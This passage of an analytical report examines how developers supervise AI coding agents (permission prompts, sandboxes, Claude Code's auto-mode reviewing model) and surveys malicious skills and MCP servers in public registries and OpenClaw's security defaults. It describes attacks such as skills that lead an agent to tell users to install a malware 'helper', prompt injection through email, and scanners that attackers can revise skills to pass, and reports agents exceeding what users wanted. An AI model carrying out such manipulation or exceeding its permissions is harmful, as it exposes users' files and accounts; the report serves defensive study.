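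Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach. Few people have preferences about routine actions such as listing the files in a folder, so the rejected plans may not show whether users read requests for those actions.

An experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers knew which command testers should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.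 This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts.

The testers may have scored poorly because of risk compensation, with the setting making them careless. They worked in a sandbox-like environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so a destructive command would have done them little harm. Anthropic reports no comparison group working on their own computers, so the experiment can't distinguish risk compensation from ordinary inattention.

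When it introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, Anthropic said the feature had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

The 84% figure measures interruptions rather than harm. The agent still takes the actions that no longer trigger a prompt, and the sandbox limits their effects. A developer who would have approved nearly every prompt anyway loses little protection when the prompts disappear, and she gains a boundary that works even when she isn't paying attention. She may also read the remaining prompts a little more closely because there are fewer of them, which is important because they include requests to reach something outside the sandbox.

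Neither figure measures how many new tools people tried. A user who installs nothing could approve the same share of prompts as one who installs a new MCP server every day. To test the adoption claim, Anthropic would have to count the servers and skills each user adds before and after turning on the sandbox, and check how many of those tools the user vetted before giving them real data.

### How supervision changes with experience

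Anthropic also studied how much freedom people give its agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the company examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its public API, which lets other programs use its models.

The Decoder reports that new users turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so roughly twice as often. They also interrupt Claude more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's study. A turn is the work the agent does in reply to one message.

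Anthropic takes the two trends to mean that new users tend to check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Part of the increase in interruptions may come from auto-approval itself, because users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while users on auto-approval have to interrupt it.

Watching an agent and interrupting it works better against misunderstandings than against hostile tools. An agent that has misunderstood its task may spend several minutes doing the wrong thing, which gives an attentive user time to notice. A hostile tool could copy a password in a fraction of a second without showing anything on the screen.

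Experience may not be what makes people auto-approve more. Those who stayed for hundreds of sessions probably liked the agent more than those who gave up, and may have trusted it more from the start. Some of the extra auto-approval may also have happened inside sandboxes, where it is much less dangerous. The interruption figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Claude Code gained its sandbox a month later.

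### Auto mode as another way to avoid prompts

In early 2026, Claude Code users who were tired of permission prompts could turn on the sandbox or switch off permission checks altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against switching off the checks outside an isolated environment and introduces an alternative, auto mode, in which a separate language model decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), written on 24 March, the day the feature came out, quotes documentation saying that this model blocks actions that go beyond the task, affect systems it doesn't recognise as trusted, or seem to result from hostile text.

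Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a reviewing model checks the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools generally go to the reviewing model, which makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so persuasive text in either can't sway it directly.

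In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. The model usually missed these real cases because it mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a big improvement on turning off all checks, but arguably worse than carefully reading every prompt.

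The August experiment suggests that few people read commands carefully before approving them. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and let through only six that testers had refused. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each one for different work. Anthropic also relied on a language model to grade the harm. Still, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.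 Its staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

For many users, auto mode removes one reason to turn on a sandbox, which was to get fewer permission prompts. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. In 2025, developers who did this work got fewer prompts in return. They now get fewer prompts by default, but auto mode doesn't isolate the programs they run.

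Auto mode may well treat strangers' code more cautiously than she does. Its standard rules block the agent from running code copied from outside repositories, but allow it to install packages that the project already lists. However, the reviewing model checks only the agent's actions. If she installs a local MCP server herself and doesn't sandbox it, the server's code can read her files without any call from the agent, so the reviewing model can't check those reads.

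### Permissive settings on unknown computers

People also avoid prompts by writing permanent rules into their agents' settings. For *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), UpGuard analyzed more than 18,000 agent configuration files from public code projects on GitHub. One in five let the agent delete files without restriction. Almost as many let it save changes to a project's main code without human review, and 14.5% let it run any Python program.

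UpGuard sells products that look for risky settings of this kind, and the title of its report presents a finding about files as one about developers. One developer can publish several files, and other people can copy them. Developers who publish their settings may also differ from those who keep them private.

Such permissions also don't show whether the agent was in a sandbox, because a developer can start a container or virtual machine before the agent, using a different file or none. A rule that permits every deletion is reckless on a laptop but may be reasonable on a disposable machine. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run in it without asking for approval. UpGuard's announcement doesn't mention sandboxes, so some of the files it counts as dangerous may belong to people who were following Anthropic's advice.

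Anthropic's records cover private settings too. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so together they represent either about 48% or about 24% of active users.

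A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic advises this only in isolated environments, but it gives no figure for how many of those sessions ran in one. It is therefore unclear whether most of these people were using sandboxes much as Anthropic intended, or whether a large group was working with neither permission prompts nor isolation.

### Why people work without a sandbox

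Prasakis also asked the 68 coding agent users in his survey for their reasons. The table shows the answers from the 35 who had never used a sandbox. They could choose more than one reason.

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 |
| The security benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient | 7 |
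| Had looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Only four had looked into sandboxes and been put off by the difficulty. A simpler sandbox wouldn't help most of the others unless somebody told them about it or turned it on for them.

Another seven respondents relied on a built-in sandbox. If those sandboxes were switched on, these seven and the 26 current sandbox users made up almost half of the respondents. But Claude Code was by far the most popular agent in the survey, and its built-in sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers.

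Effort mattered more to the seven people who had used a sandbox and stopped, six of whom said the security benefit wasn't worth it. Among the 33 current and former users, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with network connections, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

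These complaints are mostly about everyday work. A sandbox may be little trouble for someone testing a stranger's server on made-up records, who has few files to share and few accounts to log in to. If a developer then wants to use the server every day with her own files and accounts, these annoyances would give her a good reason to move it out of the sandbox.

Prasakis designed the survey to guide development of his own sandbox, and respondents chose most of their answers from his list, which may have influenced what they reported. Still, his results suggest that many people already experiment with agents on unprotected computers.

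### How isolation affects permission decisions

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked developers more directly about isolation. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries, half of them in Sweden. They then based a survey on the main findings and recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

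Most respondents (82.2%) said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent was in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees also said they paid less attention there. One of them, who had once worried about permissions, said that after seeing similar requests again and again, "I stopped caring".

Granting more permissions in a sandbox is often sensible. But it is a mistake for developers to be as quick to approve requests that reach outside the sandbox, such as contacting a new address or reading another folder. Salerno and colleagues didn't ask whether people treat such requests differently.

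In the survey, 63.6% of respondents said they checked unexpected requests more closely, and 57.0% said that trusting a tool or its maker, because of past use or a good reputation, made them readier to approve requests. Some interviewees were wary of unfamiliar commands and of installing packages. Developers would therefore probably scrutinise an unknown MCP server more closely at first than a familiar one.

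That scrutiny may not last. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. A week of sandbox trials could have the same effect on the developer, who would see the server make the same harmless requests every day. By the time she promoted it, she might be treating it as a familiar tool without having read its code.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, looked at what people approve without much thought. They recruited developers in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions and discarded the rest, mostly because those were incomplete, duplicated or finished too quickly.

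Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet, outside services or connected tools. This last category would include calls to a stranger's MCP server, so developers appear to be least careful with the actions that matter most for unknown tools.

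Developers who reviewed code carefully were almost as likely as others to approve their agents' actions without close review. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Even developers who read every line their agents write may let them call tools the developers know nothing about.

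People who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who follow the subject closely also feel more able to judge which requests are safe. Hearing about a malicious tool may do little by itself to make developers check the next one.

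Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a request without close review can be reasonable when the action is familiar or low-risk. They didn't ask whether the agent was running in a sandbox, so some of the approvals that seem careless may have had little potential for harm.

### Comparing stated beliefs with behaviour

People probably overestimate how carefully they read permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers were different people with less to lose, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both studies suggest that how careful developers think they are is a poor guide to how well they would spot a harmful request.

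Other survey answers agree better with the usage records. Salerno and colleagues found that 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permissions. That is compatible with Anthropic's figures, in which 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command, and the other 38% had done neither.

The evidence is mixed on whether protection makes people bolder. The 82.2% who said they would grant permissions more readily in an isolated environment were describing their own tendencies. Wu and colleagues compared how much autonomy developers gave their agents with the safeguards those developers used. Of these developers, 53% restricted what their agents could access. If such restrictions made people bolder, developers who used them should have given their agents more autonomy, but Wu and colleagues found no significant link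 between autonomy and any safeguard.

As with cyber insurance, cautious people may be more likely to choose the protection, which would hide any increase in risk-taking it caused. In addition, the autonomy question covered development work such as testing and planning, not the choice of new tools.

Some developers say better protection would change what they delegate. Wu and colleagues asked what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy, and 34 of the 175 usable answers mentioned ways to limit or undo damage, such as sandboxes and the ability to restore earlier versions. These people may be holding back because they fear mistakes, so a good sandbox could lead them to take risks they now avoid. But they might only let an agent work longer on their own code, without having it use tools made by strangers.

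## What is in the public registries of agent tools

Developers approve most of what their agents ask to do, so their safety depends heavily on how many of the available tools are harmful. Since the end of 2025, researchers have scanned hundreds of thousands of entries in the public registries to find out. The share of skills they report as bad ranges from about 0.1% to almost half, mostly because they counted different things.

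### From publication to installation

Every skill has a file called SKILL.md, which contains the skill's name, a short description and instructions. At first, the agent sees only the names and descriptions of the skills on its computer. It reads a skill's instructions when the description matches the user's task.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares how three registries distribute skills. ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw, keeps its own copy of each skill. Skills.sh only links to skills on GitHub and adds a new one whenever somebody downloads it with the site's command-line tool, so authors don't have to submit their work. SkillsDirectory also links to GitHub but moderates submissions.

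A registry that only links to skills hosted elsewhere doesn't control what users receive. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 listings for skills that no longer existed at the listed location. They also found that a stranger could have taken over the addresses of seven abandoned repositories, and with them 121 listed skills. These skills had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent such takeovers.

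ClawHub controls its files, but it had little information about the people who uploaded them. In early 2026, publishing a skill there required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

Some registries now scan skills automatically. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, report that ClawHub uses its own scanner and ones from NVIDIA and Tencent, while Skills.sh shows results from three security companies. They found no scanner at skills.rest or at SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files. Scan results appear beside the listing, and the user usually has to interpret them.

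### Two counts of the same registries

Two studies with Yi Liu as first author examined skills.rest and SkillsMP a month apart and produced very different numbers. In the first, *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, near-empty files, skills in other languages and skills whose repositories had gone. Their program checked these for 14 suspicious patterns and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills and at least one high-severity pattern in 5.2%.

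"Vulnerability" here covers deliberate theft, careless code and practices that could do harm but often don't, such as failing to specify which version of another program the skill needs. In a smaller sample sorted by purpose, 67.4% of the security-testing skills had a vulnerability, partly because such tools imitate attacks. The high-severity figure of 5.2% is narrower, but the program assigned severity from the pattern alone, and nobody had judged those skills to be malicious.

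The second study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), did judge whether skills were malicious. It covered 98,380 skills collected from the same two registries in January 2026. A pattern search flagged 4,287 of them, or 4.4%, close to the earlier high-severity figure. The researchers ran every flagged skill in a container baited with fake keys and recorded which files it opened and which addresses it contacted. Of the flagged skills, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is about one in 27 of the flagged skills and 0.16% of the total.

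The count of 157 could be too low. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each run after 60 seconds, so they could have missed a skill that waits before acting. The count could also be too high, because Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 to be harmless and the other 28 to be risky without bad intent or impossible to classify. Counting only the 95 lowers the share of malicious skills to about 0.1%.

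A later scan of other registries gave a similar figure. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, used a language model to search about 134,000 skills on LobeHub, Skills.sh and ClawHub. They reviewed 359 suspicious skills by hand and confirmed 131 as malicious, about 0.1% of the total. They had set their detector to flag few skills, to limit manual checking, so they probably missed some malicious ones.

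A few very active attackers can greatly change these shares. One attacker, either a person or a group, made 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills, mostly by using a template to imitate well-known brands. Without those skills, the malicious share in January would have been less than half as large.

### ClawHub during an attack

The highest shares of malicious skills come from ClawHub in early February 2026, when attackers were flooding it. *ASTELD* (2026) lists the successive counts. Koi Security, which disclosed the campaign, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. Bitdefender, another security company, then found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. A later count reached 1,184, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes these to twelve accounts, one of which published 677.

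Several papers report that about 20% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, but they disagree on the count. *SkillGate* (2026) equates that share with 1,184 malicious skills, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) with just over 800. At 20%, the first count implies a registry of about 5,900 skills and the second a registry of about 4,000. If ClawHub already had 10,700 skills, 1,184 would be 11%. Perhaps some writers divided a later count of malicious skills by the registry's earlier size.

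Researchers at the security company Snyk found far fewer malicious skills at almost the same time. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) examined 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February. Their scanner found a critical issue in 13.4% of them, and human reviewers confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. The researchers say they hadn't had time to check everything the scanner flagged. The 76 include copies that attackers had republished under new names or accounts.

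The table puts the main figures side by side.

| What the researchers counted | Registry | Share of skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one vulnerability | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 26.1% | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| Malicious, in the most common summary | ClawHub | About 20% | *SkillGate* |
| Malicious, in Koi Security's audit | ClawHub | 12% | *ASTELD* |
| Malicious, in Bitdefender's scan | ClawHub | 8% | *ASTELD* |
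| At least one high-severity pattern | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 5.2% | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| Malicious, confirmed by hand | ClawHub | 1.9% | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| Malicious, confirmed by behaviour | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 0.16% | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Malicious, after a second review | skills.rest, SkillsMP | About 0.1% | Yang and colleagues |

Removals make the shares even harder to compare. The registries took down all 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. On ClawHub, 8 of the 76 skills that Snyk reported were still available when its report came out, so counting only live skills would have made the registry look much cleaner. Liu, Wang and colleagues left out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, and warn that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among them. Counting the remaining skills also misses copies that people installed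 before a removal, because deleting a listing doesn't uninstall the skill.

The developer's own chance of picking a harmful skill could therefore be below 0.4%, low enough for a trial on her laptop under the earlier cost model, or well above 3.75%, too high even for a sandboxed trial.

### What a scanner's warning is worth

Scanners often disagree about which skills are suspicious. In March 2026, ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% at Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory. Holzbauer and colleagues doubted that the registries themselves differed that much. They compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but only one scanner flagged 6,032 of those, and all five flagged just 33.

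Many false alarms arise because legitimate and malicious skills perform the same actions. For example, both logging in to a service and stealing credentials require a skill to read a password or key. Yang and colleagues describe a skill for making phone calls that a scanner blocked because it sent a key to the server of the company that had issued the key, which is an ordinary login. Access to credentials or other local data accounted for 36% of the findings they examined behind false alarms.

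Holzbauer and colleagues tried to resolve such cases by looking at the GitHub project around each skill. For example, a skill that changes cloud servers looks less suspicious in the repository of a cloud-management program. They sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model scanner had flagged. In 2,887 cases, a language model compared the skill with the project's description and code. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

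The 0.52% figure is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, not the share of all skills that are malicious. The sample also left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place, because its skills have no surrounding project. The method favours anything that looks like a real project. To save money, the study limited the model to 100 lines from each of three code files, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code further down. Two researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and found them all benign, which is good evidence that scanners raise too many alarms, but a sample of 18 would usually miss a rare malicious project.

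Even a very good scanner would raise mostly false alarms if few skills were malicious. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best one missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. If it scanned 100,000 skills, of which 160 were malicious, as in the January count, it would catch about 149 and raise about 6,290 false alarms, so only one flagged skill in 43 would be malicious.

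A clean result from the same scanner would be more informative, because only about one in 8,000 of the skills that passed would be malicious, compared with one in 625 before the scan. The true share is probably higher, because researchers wrote most of the malicious skills in the test, and the scanners tended to do worse on real ones. All six scanners also have public code, so an attacker can revise a skill until it passes.

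Which scanner a user relies on matters a lot. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner flagged none of the benign skills in the test, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. With NVIDIA's scanner, which ClawHub also uses, users see a warning not to install 45.8% of the registry's skills. They will probably learn to ignore such a frequent warning, just as they learn to click through permission prompts.

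### Skills that ask for something else first

For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. The registry had since removed many of them, so the researchers recovered those from old versions of public repositories. Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3%) relied on a false prerequisite. Each offered to do something ordinary but told the agent or the user to first install another program, which was the malware.

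*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines one such skill, which was presented as a tool for fetching financial data but had no working function. Its instructions led the agent to tell the user about a required helper program, in wording that looked like a normal installation note. The helper was stored elsewhere, so a scanner that read only the skill's own files would have found no harmful code.

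Scanners can still detect a known campaign. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of the 703 skills, perhaps because security companies already knew much of the malware. It caught only 21.6% of Guo and colleagues' full collection, which included thousands of other attacks they had generated and tested.

The 86.3% is a share of uploads, and many of the uploads were copies. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 skills. After removing duplicates, Yang and colleagues found only 193 distinct skills and confirmed 148 as malicious. Guo and colleagues had also searched for more skills by accounts named in earlier reports, which would favour large campaigns that were already known. False prerequisites were clearly the main method of those campaigns, but may be less common among attackers who publish one skill and attract no attention.

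A sandbox helps against this method only if the extra program stays inside it. Suppose the developer tries a skill in a sandbox that can connect only to a short list of approved addresses. The agent reads that it needs a helper program, fails to download it, and reports that she has to install it. She could allow the download, and the helper would then run inside the sandbox. Or she could install it on her laptop, because setting up a missing program feels like routine maintenance. The malware would then have full access to her files, even though the sandbox had worked as designed.

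A strict sandbox might make the second choice more tempting, since more installations fail inside it. None of these studies measured how often people respond that way. A request to install other software wouldn't be enough to warn her, because many legitimate skills need it too. Yang and colleagues found that scanners wrongly blocked skills over ordinary installation commands, including the official one for a popular developer tool. She should stop if she is asked to install something outside the sandbox for a skill she is still testing.

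### Counts of MCP servers

Researchers have also surveyed MCP servers, but mostly for weaknesses rather than confirmed malice. Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 entries from six registries for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. Four of the registries only list links, while the other two, Smithery and npm, also store the code. A user installs a server by copying a few lines into her agent's settings.

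Li and Gao found that some listings on one registry included the server owner's private access token in the sample settings. Anyone who copied the token could have changed a server that its users already trusted. Li and Gao also built a program that inspects a server before installation. They ran it on servers from the four link-only registries and found 833 with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. The 833 are 1.2% of all the entries and must be a larger share of the servers the program inspected.

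*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) summarises other measurements. One group found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and another judged more than half of the projects on six marketplaces to be invalid or of little value. Neither figure is comparable to the count of 157 malicious skills. A flawed server may come from an honest but careless author, and the flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it.

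Users probably can't make up for weak checks by looking carefully at the servers themselves. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) reports that in earlier user studies, many people had difficulty identifying malicious servers.

Many listed servers may not be running. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched eleven sources for live servers on the public internet and confirmed about 640. Of the 464 that answered in one search, 193 were gone three days later. The paper calls its total a conservative lower bound, since an internet-wide scan in May had estimated more than 21,000 addresses related to MCP. Local servers wouldn't appear in either count.

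### Supply and use

The registries show what people publish, which can be very different from what they install. *@skills* (2026) found that fifteen repositories held 51% of 56,245 skills, and that the two largest were aggregators, which copy other people's skills in bulk. These copies make a registry larger without adding new tools.

Installations concentrate on a few skills. On Skills.sh, only 755 of 62,219 skills had more than 1,000 installations, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. *Agent Skills* (2026) found that web-search skills had the most downloads per skill of any category, averaging 1,268, although they made up 1.4% of listings. Skills for controlling local files averaged 42 downloads.

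The skills people typically install may be safer than the typical skill listed in a registry. Snyk's scanner found critical issues in none of the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh, but in 13.4% of all skills on ClawHub. However, attackers in the ClawHub campaign inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above the ones they imitated. A developer could therefore choose the most popular skill in a category and still get a malicious one.

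Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked monthly downloads from November 2024 to February 2026 but could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download records. It left out remote servers and treats downloads as a sign of interest rather than a record of use. One of its examples is a developer who adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. If she starts a new one for every task, she may download the same server hundreds of times. Sandboxes could therefore raise download counts without anyone adopting another tool.

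The registries are therefore weak evidence for the adoption claim. They would contain many unvetted tools even if no user had a sandbox, because publishing takes little effort and some sites copy whatever tools they find. Anthropic introduced skills and a sandbox in Claude Code in the same month, October 2025, so skill installations and sandbox use would have started to rise together whether or not one caused the other.

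Researchers would have better evidence if they followed the same tools and users over time. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that earlier datasets on MCP don't track how adoption changes. Skills.sh already collects usage data through its command-line tool. If it also recorded which installations took place in containers and which came from the same user, researchers could at least measure how often people who try a skill in a container later install it outside one.

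They would still be comparing people who choose sandboxes with people who don't. A company could avoid this by turning on a sandbox for a random half of its developers and, some months later, counting how many unvetted tools each half had connected to real data. Anthropic could run an easier test with its existing records. It built Claude Code's sandbox on features of macOS and Linux, so Windows users presumably had less access to it. If installations of little-known skills grew as fast among Windows users as among everyone else, the sandbox probably wasn't the cause.

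## OpenClaw: mass experimentation with a risky agent

In February 2026, attackers flooded ClawHub, the skills registry for the agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw's history shows what happened when thousands of people tried a risky agent within a few weeks and decided for themselves whether to isolate it, though this evidence can't replace a randomised test.

### How it spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a way to talk to a coding agent through WhatsApp. The user installs a program called the Gateway, which runs continuously on a computer she controls. It receives her messages from apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, passes them to a language model, and runs the tools the model calls. If she connects her accounts, the agent can answer her email or rearrange her calendar while she is out.

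*Agents Unleashed*, an article about the hype, mentions a post on the technology site Hacker News in late January that drew attention to the project. On 27 January, Steinberger renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. Three days later he renamed it OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, João Cruz quotes Steinberger as saying that his weekend project had gained over 100,000 stars on GitHub and 2 million visitors in a week.

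Stars and visits measure interest rather than use. Another widely quoted number came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 27 January. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) referred to "770k toy agents" there, but he also said that some of the activity was faked. One person could presumably also register many agents.

### What OpenClaw could reach by default

OpenClaw's developers were open about the danger. *Security* (2026), a page of their documentation from 17 January, calls giving an agent shell access to one's own machine "spicy" and warns that no setup is perfectly secure.

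The software already had a sandbox, but users had to turn it on. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, from the documentation for version 2026.2.1, describes the sandbox as optional and says that without it, tools run directly on the host. By July, the documentation said "Sandboxing is off by default". OpenClaw's *Configuration*, from September, still lists "off" as the default.

OpenClaw can also run commands on the host without asking for approval when a single trusted person operates it, according to its September *Security trust model*. The developers call this default "intentional UX", meaning they chose this user experience deliberately, and the documentation had already described it in May.

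The same document tells users to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage this could cause. That is good advice, but the defaults leave users to carry it out. The developers also don't treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability in OpenClaw unless it gets past a sandbox, a policy or a check on who may use the agent. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, since nobody can yet make a model immune to prompt injection, but it does little for users who run the agent without a sandbox.

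Once a user turns the sandbox on, its defaults are strict. Tools run in a Docker container with no network access, a separate workspace, and none of the host's environment variables. The user has to build the container's image first, and OpenClaw warns that the standard image lacks Node, a program that some skills need. To install Node during setup, she has to allow network access, make the container's system files writable, and give the installer full administrative rights inside it. She could prepare a custom image instead, but that also takes work, so she could easily end up weakening the sandbox before she tests a skill in it.

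The documentation's short example of how to turn on the sandbox can also mislead users, because it uses a mode that isolates group chats and other secondary sessions but leaves the agent's main session on the host. That mode makes sense if the main worry is messages from strangers, but it doesn't protect a developer who copies the example and then tries a skill written by a stranger in her main session.

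Even the strictest mode leaves the Gateway on the host. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* counts 470 security advisories, or reports of flaws, filed by researchers between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 73 came by mid-February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 after that. The connection that other programs use to control the Gateway and the channels through which messages arrive together account for more of the advisories than any other part of the software. OpenClaw's sandbox was designed to contain tools, so it does little about flaws in the connection or the channels. Running OpenClaw on a separate computer contains the Gateway as well, which is a good reason to prefer that setup.

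### Spare computers and everyday ones

Many users installed OpenClaw on a separate computer. Cruz mentions old laptops, servers rented for about $5, and Apple's Mac mini desktops, which "judging by the community" many people bought for this purpose. He thinks cloud servers were the most common choice among the installations he studied. Influencers recommended them while warning that OpenClaw had no guardrails.

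Others ran OpenClaw on their work computers. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* reports that people tend to deploy it outside their company's normal process for distributing software. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that finds such installations, but it also has data from company laptops that outside researchers lack.

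These accounts are impressions and don't show what share of users chose each approach. Internet scans can't measure this either, because they miss any installation that accepts connections only from its own computer, whether an everyday laptop or a Mac mini at home. Rented servers are much easier to find. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found at least 30% of visible installations on the servers of one provider, Alibaba Cloud, but its *OpenClaw in the Wild* warns that this share probably reflects what the scans can detect.

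Running the agent on a separate computer isn't proof of caution, either. An assistant that answers messages at any hour needs a machine that stays on, which a laptop often doesn't. Someone could have bought a Mac mini for that reason alone and then signed in to all her usual accounts on it.

### What a separate machine protects

Running OpenClaw on a new Mac mini protects the files on the user's laptop, as long as she doesn't copy them across or let the agent log in to the laptop. But if she connects her mailbox to the agent, an attacker who controls the agent can read her mail and write to her colleagues in her name without access to the laptop.

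Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, uses email as its main example of this problem, because read and write access to a mailbox supplies all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Chat apps are another route, because anyone who can message an OpenClaw agent with tools can use the authority its owner has given it. The developers say that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". By default, most channels send unknown senders a pairing code, which keeps strangers out but doesn't protect the agent from malicious instructions in an email it reads.

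The earlier cost model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmful skill would cost the developer $20,000 on her laptop: $6,000 through the files stored there and $14,000 through her mail and other accounts. She rents a server for $5 and connects the same accounts, so she avoids only the $6,000 loss. The highest chance of harm she should accept rises from 0.4% to about 0.54%. It would rise to 3.75% if the server removed nine-tenths of the loss. If she wrongly believes that it does, she will try many skills that she should have left alone.

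She could get most of the missing protection by creating new accounts for the agent. But a new mailbox would have no email for the agent to help with, so a user who likes OpenClaw has a strong reason to connect her real one. Connecting it doesn't change the machine, and it may not feel like moving the agent from testing to real use.

### How many installations strangers could reach

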